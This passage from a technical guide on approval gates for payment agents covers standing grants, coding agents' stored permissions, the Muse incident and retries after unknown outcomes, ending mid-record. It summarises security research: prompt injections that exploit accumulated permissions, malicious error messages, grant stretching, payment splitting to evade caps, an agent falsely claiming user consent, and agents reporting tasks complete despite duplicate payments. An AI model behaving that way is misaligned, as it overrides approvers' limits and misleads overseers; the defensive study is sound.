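This works only if the manager knows that the confirmation is for a second payment. After a lost reply, the agent's repeat request might bring up another approval card, and a busy manager might confirm it, thinking the first payment had failed. The ledger would record two valid confirmations and the supplier would be paid twice, even though every inequality in the chain held. The system should search the ledger for the same action before it shows a new card. If it finds a Prepared slot, it should settle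 that payment first. If it finds a Committed one, the card should show that the same payment has already gone out, so that the manager can decide whether to make another.

If an approval allows two executions and the reply to the first instalment gets lost, the agent might use the second execution as a retry. The total would still be 1,000 dollars, but the second instalment could go out a month early. It is better to make the payments different actions by adding "instalment 1 of 2" or "instalment 2 of 2" to the reference and giving each its own earliest payment date. The manager, the gate and anyone reading the bank statement can then tell them apart.

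## Approval evidence reused for a different action

*Cross-action evidence* is evidence produced for one action and offered to justify another. Suppose a manager approves payment of invoice 1042, and the agent then requests payment of invoice 1043, from the same supplier, and presents the approval for 1042. A gate that checks only whether the approval is genuine, unexpired and unused will allow the unapproved payment.

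In a substitution, the contents of a single request change after approval. When approval evidence is reused for a different action, there are two separate requests, and neither changes. In a replay, the approved payment runs again, but here the payment for 1042 may not have run at all. Making approvals single-use therefore doesn't help. The approval for 1042 is still unused, so paying 1043 consumes it, and the gate then refuses the payment for 1042, which the manager did approve.

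Other kinds of evidence can be misused in the same way:

| Evidence | What it shows about invoice 1042 | Result if a system accepts it for invoice 1043 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The manager agreed to pay it | The company pays 1043 without the manager's agreement |
| Policy decision | The spending rules allowed it | Nobody applies the rules to 1043 |
| Test result | The invoice matched its purchase order | Nobody compares 1043 with its order |
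| Receipt | The bank paid it | The accounts show 1043 as settled, but the supplier gets nothing |

Comparing digests solves the problem for a one-off approval, because the two invoice numbers give different digests. Standing grants are harder because they are meant to cover later actions. The gate needs a rule for which later actions a grant covers, and that rule may be much broader than the user expects.

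### The rules that coding agents store

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines such rules in eight coding agents. It calls the problem *residual authority replay*, though the earlier approval is usually reused for a new action or for an old command in changed surroundings.

When a user chooses "always allow", the agent saves the approved action as a rule and may drop some details, which then can't limit how the rule is used later. To find out which details remain, the researchers started at the code where each agent decides whether to ask the user and traced the data behind that decision back through the saved rules to the original approval. They also labelled each part of the approved action, such as the program name, the arguments and the project, and tracked which labels reached the stored rule.

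The researchers then checked their reading of the code against the agents' own approval software. They created a grant in the normal way and varied one detail of the action at a time. If the software allowed the changed action without requesting approval, the rule ignored that detail. They repeated the test in new tasks and sessions to see how long the grant lasted. They also tried an action that nobody had approved, to confirm that the software still requested approval for other actions.

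Four of the agents store reusable permissions with very different scopes. If a user permanently approves the command `python3 runner.py`, the rules work like this:

| Agent | What the rule keeps | What can then run without asking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | The exact command | The same command in the same project |
| Codex | The beginning of the command | Commands that begin with `python3 runner.py`, in any project |
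| Gemini CLI | The program name | Any `python3` command |
| Goose | The tool name | Any shell command |

Codex can also store a shorter beginning of a command, such as `python3` alone. The stored rule omits the project, the task and the reason for the approval. If a payment agent stored approvals the way Goose does, it would record only `send_payment`, so approving payment of invoice 1042 would also approve payment of invoice 1043 and payments to anyone else.

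Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly permissions build up. They took actions that would have needed approval at the start and calculated what share of them each agent would allow after a given number of ordinary tasks. Goose would allow all of them after one task. Gemini CLI would allow 12 per cent after one task, 44 per cent after two and 84 per cent after 64. Codex and OpenCode would allow only 12 and 11 per cent after 64 tasks. Their similar results suggest that the share depends on how often users repeat commands as well as on how precisely the rule is written.

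### How old grants help later attacks

The researchers next measured whether stored permissions make planted instructions more dangerous. They used 508 attack cases from AgentDojo and added software that imitated the agents' approval rules. Before each attack, they gave the agent the permissions it would have collected from up to 64 harmless tasks, which they selected without checking whether the permissions would help the attacker. They divided the chance of a successful attack into three parts:

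$$\Pr(\text{success})=\Pr(\text{attempt})\times\Pr(\text{runs unasked}\mid\text{attempt})\times\Pr(\text{success}\mid\text{runs unasked}).$$

For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after 64 tasks, this gives $0.476\times0.995\times0.741\approx0.351$, or 35.1 per cent. The last factor is below one because an agent with permission to act may still fail to do what the attacker wants. Attacks succeeded 27.9 per cent of the time with GPT-4.1, but almost never with Llama 3.3 or Claude Sonnet 5, which rarely attempted the harmful action. As permissions accumulated, attacks succeeded more often because the software stopped requesting approval, not because the models attempted harmful actions more often.

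Without earlier permissions, the attack success rate was zero for every model because the test blocked any harmful action that needed a new approval, as if the approver always refused. Real approvers let some attacks through, so earlier permissions would probably add less than 35 percentage points in practice. AgentDojo has only 97 ordinary tasks, so a history of 64 tasks may cover most of the tools an attacker needs.

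Narrower rules helped a great deal. The next table gives the range for the four models that were clearly affected, after 64 tasks:

| What a later action must match | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The tool | 11.4–35.1% |
| The tool and a general destination, such as an email domain | 1.6–11.6% |
| The tool and the exact recipient, file or other resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| A policy written for the current task (Progent) | 0–0.9% |
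| Exact resources that the current task needs (PAuth) | 0% |

Exact matching doesn't stop every attack, because an attacker may want to use a resource that the user approved for an earlier task. PAuth prevents this by discarding old permissions when a new task begins, so the user has to approve the same legitimate action again in every new task. No attacks succeeded in PAuth's evaluation because the tests never made the harmful action part of the user's current task.

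### The same command in a changed project

The same command can do something different later if something it relies on, such as a script or a software library, has changed. An action includes its context, so the later command counts as a different action even though its text is identical. The researchers tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose on 55 such cases from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A harmless marker file showed whether the changed part had run.

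Permissions saved from a clean run raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points. When a script's contents changed, the increase was 30 points for Codex, 60 for Gemini CLI and 90 for Goose, but only two of the 55 cases involved such a change.

These increases probably overstate how much harm a new prompt would prevent. In the Goose case that the paper describes step by step, a test program rejected the new request, but a person who saw the same familiar command might well have approved it. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent recheck the relevant context and show the user any changes. They leave open how to identify the smallest set of details that a grant must keep.

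OpenClaw already ties approvals to more context than most systems do. According to Kodathala and colleagues, "allow always" applies only to one full set of arguments in one working directory. Running the same command in another project would therefore require a new approval, but running an edited script in the same directory apparently would not. The approval could also include a digest of the script to detect edits, but the user would then get a new prompt after every edit.

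### What a standing grant should fix

A company may want one approval to cover invoices 1042 and 1043. In the reference system of Kodathala and colleagues, the manager can approve the payment of 1042 and tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds the grant from the approved call, so the agent can't write its own permissions. The grant fixes every argument except the amount, which it caps, and free text, whose length it limits. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses always stay fixed. The grant applies to one tool in one session and limits the number of uses, the total amount and the time. For the supplier, it might look like this:

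```
fixed:    send_payment, USD, account ending 4417
amount:   at most 500.00 per payment
text:     reference of at most 40 characters
limits:   3 payments, 1,200.00 in total, until 18:00 today
```

If $a_i$ is the amount of payment $i$, the gate allows payment $k$ at time $t$ only if the fixed fields match and

$$a_k\le 500,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}a_i\le 1{,}200,\quad k\le 3,\quad t<18{:}00.$$

The agent could pay 500 dollars for invoice 1042 and 450 for invoice 1043. A third payment of 300 would bring the total to 1,250, so it would need a new approval. The gate has to keep these totals in a durable record, as it does for single-use approvals.

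An agent can get around a cap on each payment by splitting a large payment into small ones. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, splitting always succeeded without a limit on the total and never succeeded with one. Their default policy also requires a new approval after five actions or 200 dollars within ten minutes, even if a grant would otherwise cover the next payment. AP2 also needs a running total. Its rules prevent an agent from changing a fixed payee or currency, but two payments that are each under budget can together exceed it unless the developer's software adds them up.

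The formal proof for the reference system covers the tool, the recipient, the amount and the number of uses, but not free text. If the invoice reference is free text, the agent can pay the supplier for an invoice that doesn't exist. Somebody still has to check the reason for each payment, even though the grant guarantees where the money goes.

### Attentive and careless approvers

In *grant stretching*, an agent uses a standing grant for an action outside its limits, such as a payment to another recipient. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with simulated approvers, comparing their full system with a similar one that offered no grants:

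| Simulated approver | Attack success without grants | Attack success with grants |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but sometimes misses a change | 20% | 0% |
| Often approves without reading | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, the changed request appears as an ordinary approval card, and the approver who reads the main fields sometimes misses the new recipient. With a grant, software checks the recipient, so catching the change no longer depends on the approver. Grants make results worse for the careless approver because one unread approval also permits the later uses. The approvers' error rates are again assumptions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

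The result suggests that creating a grant needs more care than approving one payment. The approval card should show the most that the agent could spend, here 1,200 dollars, as well as the 500 dollars it is requesting now. The manager should also have to choose the grant separately, so that an absent-minded click approves at most one payment.

### Meta's Muse and the "Always" permission

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, found that a permanent permission for Meta's AI agent Muse covered more than he had expected. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace, and that Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address without his knowledge.

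NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* gives a timeline from Robb's screenshots. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm. At 9:27, he received the automatic reply "Yep I'm here!", although Robb didn't know about the visit. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

Robb first said he hadn't approved the arrangement. According to SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, he later went through the records with Meta and found that he had chosen "Allow Always" on Muse's permission prompt for messaging buyers. The reply template included a pickup address he had entered himself. But he had expected another prompt before Muse accepted a particular offer.

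David Singleton of the Muse team gave Meta's first public response. Narváez reports in *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario* that Singleton said Muse had acted on the users' recorded instructions and consent in earlier complaints of this kind. Mint reports that Meta later said its privacy controls had not been breached and that it would make the permission prompt clearer.

Muse's general design fits this account. According to SiliconANGLE, Muse looks for an existing policy that permits a request and asks the user only if it finds none. But the public evidence is mostly Robb's account and screenshots and Meta's statements, and NDTV Profit notes that the screenshots don't show why the agent acted as it did.

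If Meta's description is right, the software applied the permission as designed. Robb thought he had approved routine messages, but on Marketplace a message can also accept an offer, reveal an address or arrange a meeting. The permission for the messaging tool therefore covered actions he regarded as separate decisions.

Limiting the length of the text wouldn't have prevented this, since a few words are enough to accept an offer. Tying the grant to one recipient would have required Robb to approve each new buyer, which removes much of the benefit of using an agent. A more practical grant might let Muse answer questions about the keyboard but require a new approval before it accepts a price, shares the address or confirms a meeting. That works only if software outside the model can recognise such messages, which is easier if accepting an offer is a separate tool call with its own price field.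 A standing grant should leave the text unrestricted only if the text can't commit the user to anything.

### The fields that evidence must carry

To prevent reuse, the evidence has to state what it was produced for, and the gate has to compare this with the action about to run. Each field below stops a different kind of reuse:

| Field | Reuse that it stops |
|---|---|
| Action digest | An approval for invoice 1042 releases payment of invoice 1043 |
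| Principal (the person or company the agent acts for) | One subsidiary's approval releases money from another subsidiary's account |
| Agent | A helper agent uses an approval given to the payments agent |
| Session | A new conversation uses an approval from yesterday's |
| Task | An approval for paying suppliers applies when the agent later books travel |
| Policy version | A decision made under an old spending limit counts after the company has lowered it |
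| Intended recipient service | A second payment service accepts an approval meant for the company's bank |

The agent and session fields address the delegation and earlier-session failures that Wang found in Claude Code. A standing grant replaces the action digest with its list of fixed fields and limits. It may also have to omit the session field. For example, an agent that pays suppliers every month starts a new session each time, so a grant tied to one session would not cover later payments. The other fields can still apply, together with an expiry date.

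*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a record that works for both policy decisions and human approvals. It contains the proposed action, the facts used in the decision, the policies and their versions, a risk assessment, and limits on the action, resource and time. Any permission issued from the record must stay within these limits, which an approver may narrow but not widen. A gate that checked such a record before acting on invoice 1042 could detect that the decision was about another invoice or based on an outdated policy.

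The gate or harness should fill in these fields from what it can observe, because an agent that fills them in can name whichever task or session matches the evidence. In one test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent falsely claimed that a user had asked it to save something to memory. The policy allowed user-requested saves without approval, so the attack succeeded against every approval design.

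### Joining fields without ambiguity

Even a complete list of fields can fail if the program joins them carelessly before signing. As with the identifier and nonce in the gateway's signed challenge, two different sets of values can then give the same text:

```
invoice 1042, 500 dollars:     "1042" + "500"  = "1042500"
invoice 104, 2,500 dollars:    "104"  + "2500" = "1042500"
```

One signature would fit both payments, because the program lost the boundary between the fields before it computed the digest.

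A separator fixes this example, since "1042|500" differs from "104|2500", but it fails if a field can contain the separator. Payee "A" with reference "B|C" and payee "A|B" with reference "C" both become "A|B|C". One solution is to write the length before each value, as in "4:1042" and "3:500", to mark where it ends. The named JSON fields in the reference system of Kodathala and colleagues also work, because JSON puts quotation marks around each text value and escapes any quotation marks inside it.

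Formulas often don't show how a program marks the boundaries between the values it joins. For example, the symbol $\|$ in Shu's code for binding an action to a state means only that the values are joined. Developers who implement such a formula have to add the boundaries themselves.

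## Retries after an unknown outcome

Suppose the harness sends the approved payment of 500 dollars for invoice 1042 and gets no reply for 30 seconds, so the outcome is unknown. The request may have failed before it reached the bank. The bank may have paid, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the bank will pay a minute from now. The timeout looks the same in all three cases. In the last two, a blind retry brings the total paid to 1,000 dollars.

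An error message can also leave the outcome unclear. The payment company Stripe advises developers in *Advanced error handling* to treat a server error with code 500 as indeterminate, because the operation may have had effects before it failed. But if Stripe rejects a request because its parameters are invalid or the caller has sent too many requests, the operation never began, so the caller can fix the problem and try again.

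Xu and colleagues found that agents often propose the same payment again when they don't know whether the first attempt succeeded. A durable approval budget doesn't show whether the bank has already paid.

### Why reading back is not enough

A careful harness would check the bank's list of payments before retrying, but Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't always prevent a double payment.

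Suppose the bank doesn't accept idempotency keys and the request times out at time $t_0$. In one possible world, the request has failed and will never run. In the other, the bank carries it out $\delta$ seconds after the timeout. Let $\lambda$ be the time a completed payment takes to appear in the bank's list. If a recovery policy always completes the payment within $T$ seconds in the first world, it pays twice in the second whenever

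$$\delta > T+\lambda.$$

The proof compares the policy's inputs in the two worlds. In the first, the supplier gets paid only if the request is sent again, so the policy must resend it within $T$ seconds. Up to that moment, the policy receives the same inputs in both worlds, a timeout and a list without the payment. Its decisions depend only on its inputs, so it also resends the request in the second world, where the original request then goes through as well.

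The next table shows this for invoice 1042, with the total paid so far in each case. The last column adds an idempotency key.

| Time | Harness | First request failed | First request delayed, no key | First request delayed, same key on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Sends the payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:30 | Times out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:00:40 | Reads the bank's list and finds no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
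| 12:00:45 | Sends the payment again, and the bank pays | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 12:01:30 | Does nothing (any delayed request now runs) | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |

The harness can avoid paying twice in two ways. If it is allowed to give up, it can stop after the timeout, though the supplier stays unpaid if the request failed. If the bank documents a maximum processing time $\Delta$, the harness can instead wait until $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$. A payment still missing from the list at that point will never arrive, so sending it again is safe. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

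Reading back can therefore confirm success much sooner than failure. If the payment is on the list at 12:00:40, the harness can stop checking. It needs a reference that identifies this payment, because otherwise an older payment of 500 dollars to the same supplier would look like a match.

### Why one key is enough

Li's second proposition is that keys solve the problem if the service carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. The harness can then resend the request with the same key until the bank acknowledges the payment, which ensures that the payment is made exactly once. For a batch of payments, the service must also resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

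The first request has to include the key. If the harness adds one only when it retries, the bank cannot connect the retry with the original, which can still go through. A key on the first request also protects against *redelivery*, where the network delivers one request twice. Redelivery produces no error, so nothing prompts the harness to check before the money has gone.

### What services promise about keys

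A service can accept keys without meeting the conditions of the proof. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) describes how a web service should handle the keys. It is a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, not yet a standard.

| Request | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| A new key | Process it normally |
| A known key and the same content, after the first request has finished | Return a result consistent with the completed request |
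| A known key while the first request is still running | Refuse with code 409 |
| A known key with different content | Refuse with code 422 |

The service can compare the contents of requests by storing a fingerprint of each one, and the draft allows the fingerprint to cover only selected fields. If a bank left the invoice number out of the fingerprint, a request for invoice 1043 that wrongly reused the key for 1042 could get the receipt for 1042. Jena and colleagues also warn that a client can't rely on a server to honor a key unless the server is already known to do so.

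Code 409 means the first payment is still running, so the agent should wait and repeat the request with the same key. Stripe warns that a new key can start a second operation.

Services also delete old keys and then treat a repeated request as new. Keys last 15 minutes according to Nuvei's *idempotency support*, 30 minutes according to Chargebee's *Idempotent requests*, and 48 hours at Lead Bank. Stripe guarantees at least 24 hours for the first version of its API. It advises developers to stop retrying after that period, whether with the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened by other means. A harness that pauses overnight during recovery could therefore pay twice at some of these companies, even if it reuses the right key.

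Services also differ in how they handle failed requests. The same version of Stripe's API saves a 500 error and returns it each time the caller repeats the key. This prevents a second payment, but the caller still can't tell whether the first one happened, so the harness has to look up the payment instead of retrying until the request succeeds. Ratepay executes the call again if the first attempt ended in a server error, which is safe only if the failed attempt left no effects.

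The service must also reserve the key when the first request arrives. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, modelled a service that checks the key on arrival but records it only after the operation finishes. The first payment passes the check but is then delayed. A retry with the same key passes the check and completes, because the service has not yet recorded the key. The delayed payment then completes without another check, so the supplier receives both payments, 1,000 dollars in total.

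Idempotency keys work well when a service enforces them properly. *UndoBench* (2026) reports no duplicate effects in 960 runs across 12 workflows when the servers recognised repeats on every workflow. Some runs still failed, for instance because the model wrote unusable arguments in a later tool call.

### The LIMBO benchmark

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to test how agents behave when an outcome is unknown. It has six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. There are 12 kinds of task, such as charging customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. LIMBO introduces one of 12 kinds of fault at a chosen call, so every model faces the same situation. Agents can read back, wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator, who knows what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes.

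A program grades each run from a ledger of the effects that occurred, regardless of what the agent reports. A duplicate counts even if the agent later refunds it. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models, in a minimal harness and three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI).

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
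|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply went missing | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service returned error 500 | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight at the timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model completed only part of the design, so the table leaves it out.

Frontier models nearly always read back after a timeout, which is why they did so well when only the reply was missing. Reading back failed when the request was still in flight. In 297 of these in-flight episodes, the agent resent the request within a minute, and 69 per cent of those episodes produced a duplicate. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using a list that updates late, and they had waited for the documented update time, counting from the error. But that time starts only when the request completes,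 and the agents didn't know when that would be.

Double-delivery rates hardly differ between models because the agent sees no error. They depend mostly on how many of the benchmark's operations accept keys.

Frontier models caused fewer duplicates when they had no way to check whether a request had gone through. The rate was 13 per cent in these cases, compared with 28 per cent when they could check a list that was always up to date and 31 per cent when the list updated late. Agents with no list to check asked the operator in 87 per cent of cases, but those with a list usually trusted it, even when it couldn't yet show a pending request.

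Agents reported the task as completed in 90 per cent of the episodes that contained a duplicate, and in 80 per cent they also listed nothing as uncertain. A manager therefore can't rely on the agent's final report to find a double payment. This doesn't show that the agents were hiding mistakes, because many had no way of knowing about the duplicate, especially after a double delivery.

These percentages describe how agents respond to faults, not how often banks or networks produce them. They may also be too favourable to the models, because every instruction ended by asking for each action to happen exactly once. Without that sentence, the duplicate rate for six models rose from 58 to 71 per cent for in-flight requests and from 12 to 22 per cent for faults that reading back can resolve.

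### Keys compared with waiting

In a further experiment with four models, Li changed the services so that every operation that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The duplicate rate after faults fell from 28 to 4 per cent overall, from 61 to 9 per cent for in-flight requests, and from 74 to 7 per cent for double delivery. Agents attached a key in 98 per cent of episodes without help from the harness.

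Across the experiments with in-flight requests, agents resent 432 requests under the original key and caused no duplicates. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68 per cent of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. The harness can prevent these duplicates by attaching a key from a durable ledger to every attempt, as CapLease does, and ignoring any key the model supplies.

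Li also tested harnesses that wait for a set time before they check and resend. In one version the delayed request always completed after 90 seconds, and in the other the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Method | Exactly one effect, 90-second delay | Exactly one effect, variable delay | Average time, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides, few services accept keys | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
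| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Agent decides, every service accepts keys | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

Waiting was the best method when the delay was short and the harness allowed enough time. With variable delays, even an hour wasn't always enough. Li chose the range of delays, so the percentages would differ at a real bank, but any fixed wait fails for requests that take longer.

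### Model, harness or service

Developers could try to prevent duplicates by choosing a better model, adding checks to the harness or changing the service. According to Li, the right choice depends on the fault. For faults that an immediate read can resolve, differences between models accounted for 53 per cent of the variation the statistical analysis could explain. For in-flight requests and double deliveries, the model accounted for only 8 per cent and the service's rules for 81 per cent. A better model therefore helps when a reply is missing, but only the service can reliably prevent the other duplicates.

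The choice of harness made little difference. Under the services' normal rules, duplicate rates were between 26 and 30 per cent in all four harnesses. But Li gave each harness the same tools and similar instructions, which removed some of their usual differences.

A harness can make matters worse. Some client libraries automatically repeat a request after a timeout, before the model sees any error. In LIMBO, this cut the share of episodes with exactly one effect from 72 to 50 per cent. A safety layer described as checking before any retry also backfired for GPT-6 Sol. The model asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate for in-flight requests rose from 50 to 71 per cent, because the layer's check couldn't detect pending requests either.

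For invoice 1042, the harness should create and attach the key, and the bank has to enforce it. How carefully the model acts matters most when the bank doesn't support keys but does provide an up-to-date list of payments.

### Justified and lucky retries

A retry can turn out well and still have been a bad decision. If the first payment happened to fail, sending another without an idempotency key gives the right result, but the agent had no way to know the first had failed. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) therefore judge a retry by the information available to the agent when it retried.

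Let $o$ be what the agent has observed, $c$ the service's guarantees, and $W(o,c)$ the set of situations that fit both. A retry $a$ is justified if

$$\mathrm{Protected}(a,c)\quad\text{or}\quad \forall w\in W(o,c):\ \mathrm{Ended}(w)\wedge\mathrm{NoEffect}(w).$$

The first part is true if the retry uses the original key and the service guarantees that it will recognise it. Otherwise, the first attempt must have ended without an effect in every situation that is still possible. The benchmark takes each decision and replays it in three such situations:

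| Decision | First attempt failed | First attempt still in flight | First attempt took effect but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 effect | 1 effect | 1 effect |
| Retry with a different key | 1 effect | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Leave the outcome unresolved | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |

The second row shows a single effect only by luck. A benchmark that tested retries only after failed first attempts would score both kinds of retry equally.

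Liu and colleagues collected 1,728 decisions on four software tasks, such as creating a release. In one experiment, the prompt included the service's guarantees and the original key. Some versions also included a second key that was useless for this request. GPT-5.6 Luna used the correct key in all 40 decisions without a second key, and in 39 of 40 when the second key was labeled an "alternative key string". When it was labeled a "candidate recovery key", Luna used the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions, retried with the wrong key in 11, and left the outcome unresolved in 19. Two related models, Sol and Terra, made the right choice every time.

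If the benchmark had scored only results, those 11 bad retries would have produced 11 apparent successes, one for each replay in which the first attempt had failed.

In the other experiment, the models were offered no key and given little information about the service. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was listed first. Liu and colleagues don't claim that either order led to better decisions. The study covers few tasks and phrasings, with extended reasoning switched off, so the effects may differ in size for other agents. The results are still a reason for developers not to let the model choose the key.

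### Error messages that give false instructions

After a timeout, an agent may read an error message that an attacker has written. Retinraj studied messages that propose a harmful way to recover:

| Proposed change | What the message might ask for with invoice 1042 |
|---|---|
| Another destination | Send the payment to a different account |
| A fresh key | Send the same payment under a new key |
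| Another resource | Pay invoice 1043 instead |
| A compensating action | Refund the first payment |

A new idempotency key is the hardest change to notice, because the amount, payee and invoice stay the same. But if the first payment went through, the bank will treat the second as a separate payment.

The main experiment used 24 simulated tasks involving invoices, support tickets and charges. In each, the first request had failed, succeeded or remained pending, and the error message was either neutral or malicious. Retinraj recorded both what the agent proposed and what took effect, because recording only the effects would miss any harmful proposal that a guard blocked.

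GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna proposed none of the harmful changes in 3,456 episodes. Messages designed to be more convincing didn't elicit any either, including in a separate test of three Claude models. Retinraj points out that the experiment therefore can't show whether the guards would have provided protection.

Such messages may still be harmful. In a small set of earlier runs, a Qwen model followed the malicious message and sent an invoice to the wrong address. The original scoring counted two of those runs as successes because the correct invoice also existed. Retinraj also cites VATS, a study with different tools and attack messages, in which models followed instructions in manipulated error messages 50 per cent of the time on average.

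The agents had more trouble with legitimate recoveries. When the first request had failed, they recovered properly in only 39 of 576 episodes. The instructions asked for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge, which an agent could take to mean one attempt. In a follow-up, agents recovered properly in 276 of 288 episodes when an added sentence defined "exactly one" as one final effect, and in all 288 when they were given a step-by-step recovery procedure. An instruction to pay invoice 1042 exactly once should therefore define "once" as one payment leaving the account, not one request.

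Malicious messages may also stop an agent from finishing its work. Luna recovered 8 fewer times out of 72 after such messages (11.1 percentage points). But many test cases shared the same templates, and the evidence is much weaker when the analysis accounts for this.

For the supplier's payment, the harness can resend its stored copy of the approved call under the stored key and ignore any changes the error message proposes, including a refund.

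### A rule for retrying

The two propositions lead to a rule for a payment with an unknown outcome:

1. If the first request carried a key that the service honours and still retains, send the identical request again with the same key.
2. Without such a key, wait until the documented limits for processing and for updating the list have both passed, then read back. If the payment is there, record it as paid. If it isn't, send it again.
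3. If the service has no such limits or no way to read back, stop and report the outcome as unknown.

The first step follows from the proof for keys. The second relies on a known time limit, a case that the proof against reading back does not cover. By the time the harness sends the request again, it has ruled out that the first request has paid or still could, so the retry is also justified in the sense of Liu and colleagues. The third step may leave the payment unfinished because, without a time limit or a key, any policy that always finishes can pay twice.

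Unlike the first step, the second depends on the documented limit covering the whole route to the bank, including any message queue that might deliver the request again later. Without a key, the new request can also be delivered twice, just as the first request could.

Before resending anything, the gate should check that invoice 1042 is still open and that the approval is still valid. The company's records also need a separate "unknown" status. If the system marks the payment as failed, another program may make a new one, and if it marks it as paid, nobody will notice if the supplier is still waiting. The report to the manager should give the time of the first attempt, the key and what the bank's list showed.

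### A service with neither keys nor read-back

Suppose the bank has an old interface that accepts payments but offers no idempotency keys and no list of past payments. Under the rule, the harness skips to the last step and stops after the timeout. It may still be able to tell from its own records whether the payment went through. If the bank confirmed the payment but the program crashed before updating the accounts, the saved confirmation is enough.

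Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested this distinction with a service that neither recognised repeats nor answered queries. When the software had saved a confirmation, it could finish without contacting the service again. When the reply was lost, the only policy that passed all their tests left the outcome unknown and kept the approval reserved so it could not be used again.

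Someone then has to find out what happened. In LIMBO, the operator always knew, but a finance manager may have to call the bank or wait for the next statement. If the request failed, the supplier gets paid late, possibly with a late fee. For a 500-dollar payment, that delay is probably better than risking a second payment, which the company would have to ask the supplier to return.

For some other actions, retrying makes sense. If an agent is alerting an engineer to a serious outage, two messages do less harm than none. The approver can allow duplicates in advance by approving "at least one message, at most three". Without such permission, the agent shouldn't decide for itself that a duplicate is acceptable.

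### An approval that expires during recovery

Suppose the manager's approval is valid until 12:15. The harness sends the payment at 12:14:50 and times out at 12:15:20, after the approval has expired.

The harness may still check the bank's list, because reading it doesn't require permission to pay. If the payment is there, the harness should record it, even if the bank completed it at 12:16. The approval was valid when the harness sent the request, and a request already on its way may not stop when the approval expires.

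Sending the payment again is a different decision. The same key prevents a second payment, but if the first request failed, the retry would make the only payment, and would make it after the approval had run out. Marla and Bhatnagar examined the closely related case in which someone withdraws permission during recovery. They ran 336 scripted histories of a refund on two workflow systems, LangGraph and Temporal, without a language model. The histories combined 14 sequences of interruptions and permission changes with three kinds of service and four recovery policies. Both systems gave the same results, so the table shows the 42 histories per policy on one of them:

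| Recovery policy | Histories handled correctly | Refunds correctly completed | Outcomes left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with a new key | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Check permission, then send again with a new key | 36 | 15 | 6 |
| Send again with the same key | 31 | 16 | 0 |
| Look up the result and never send again | 42 | 21 | 6 |

Each policy also refused the 15 refunds that lacked valid permission from the start. Reusing the key led to extra refunds in nine histories where the service didn't recognise keys or had already deleted them. In six histories, including some of those nine, the software resent the request after someone had withdrawn permission.

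The last policy got a perfect score partly because it never sends anything twice, so it would leave a failed payment unmade where the rule above would retry it. Marla and Bhatnagar also wrote the policies, the simulated service and the scoring program themselves. They acknowledge that their requirement for current permission is stricter than some systems are designed to enforce, since a repeat may count as completing a payment that was already allowed to start.

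The approval's time limit could reasonably be read as applying to the first attempt or to every attempt, so the approval form should specify which. If the form doesn't, it is safer to ask the manager again about invoice 1042, noting on the card that an earlier attempt may still go through.

The harness must not use a new key with the new approval while the first request could still complete, because the bank could pay twice. If the bank still has the original key, the harness should reuse it under the new approval. If not, the harness has to either wait until the documented time limits pass and then read back the payment's status, or leave the outcome as unknown.

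## An approval record and execution gate that cover every failure

Each defence prevents only some of these failures. A gate that only compares digests will pay a cancelled invoice, and one that only enforces single use may leave the supplier unpaid when the bank's reply goes missing. The design below combines the defences in one approval record and one gate. Its parts come from separate studies, but none of them proposes the whole design, and nobody has tested it. Parts that work alone can interfere with each other, so a company that builds this design should test them together, especially what happens if the gate crashes between two steps.

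The gate has to run where the agent can't change it, and it must hold the only login that can pay.

### The approval record

The record has a fixed part, which the manager's phone signs, and a part that changes as the payment proceeds. For invoice 1042 it might look like this:

```
FIXED (signed by the approver)
approval:     number 77, nonce
action:       stored call and its digest
card:         digest of the text on the manager's screen
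destination:  supplier 88, account ending 4417
route:        agent 12, bank API, the company's bank
context:      company, session, task, policy version 12
conditions:   invoice 1042 open, unpaid, 500.00 USD; version 17
effects:      one payment of 500.00 USD and nothing else
limits:       1 execution, valid until 18:00

CHANGING (in the gate's ledger)
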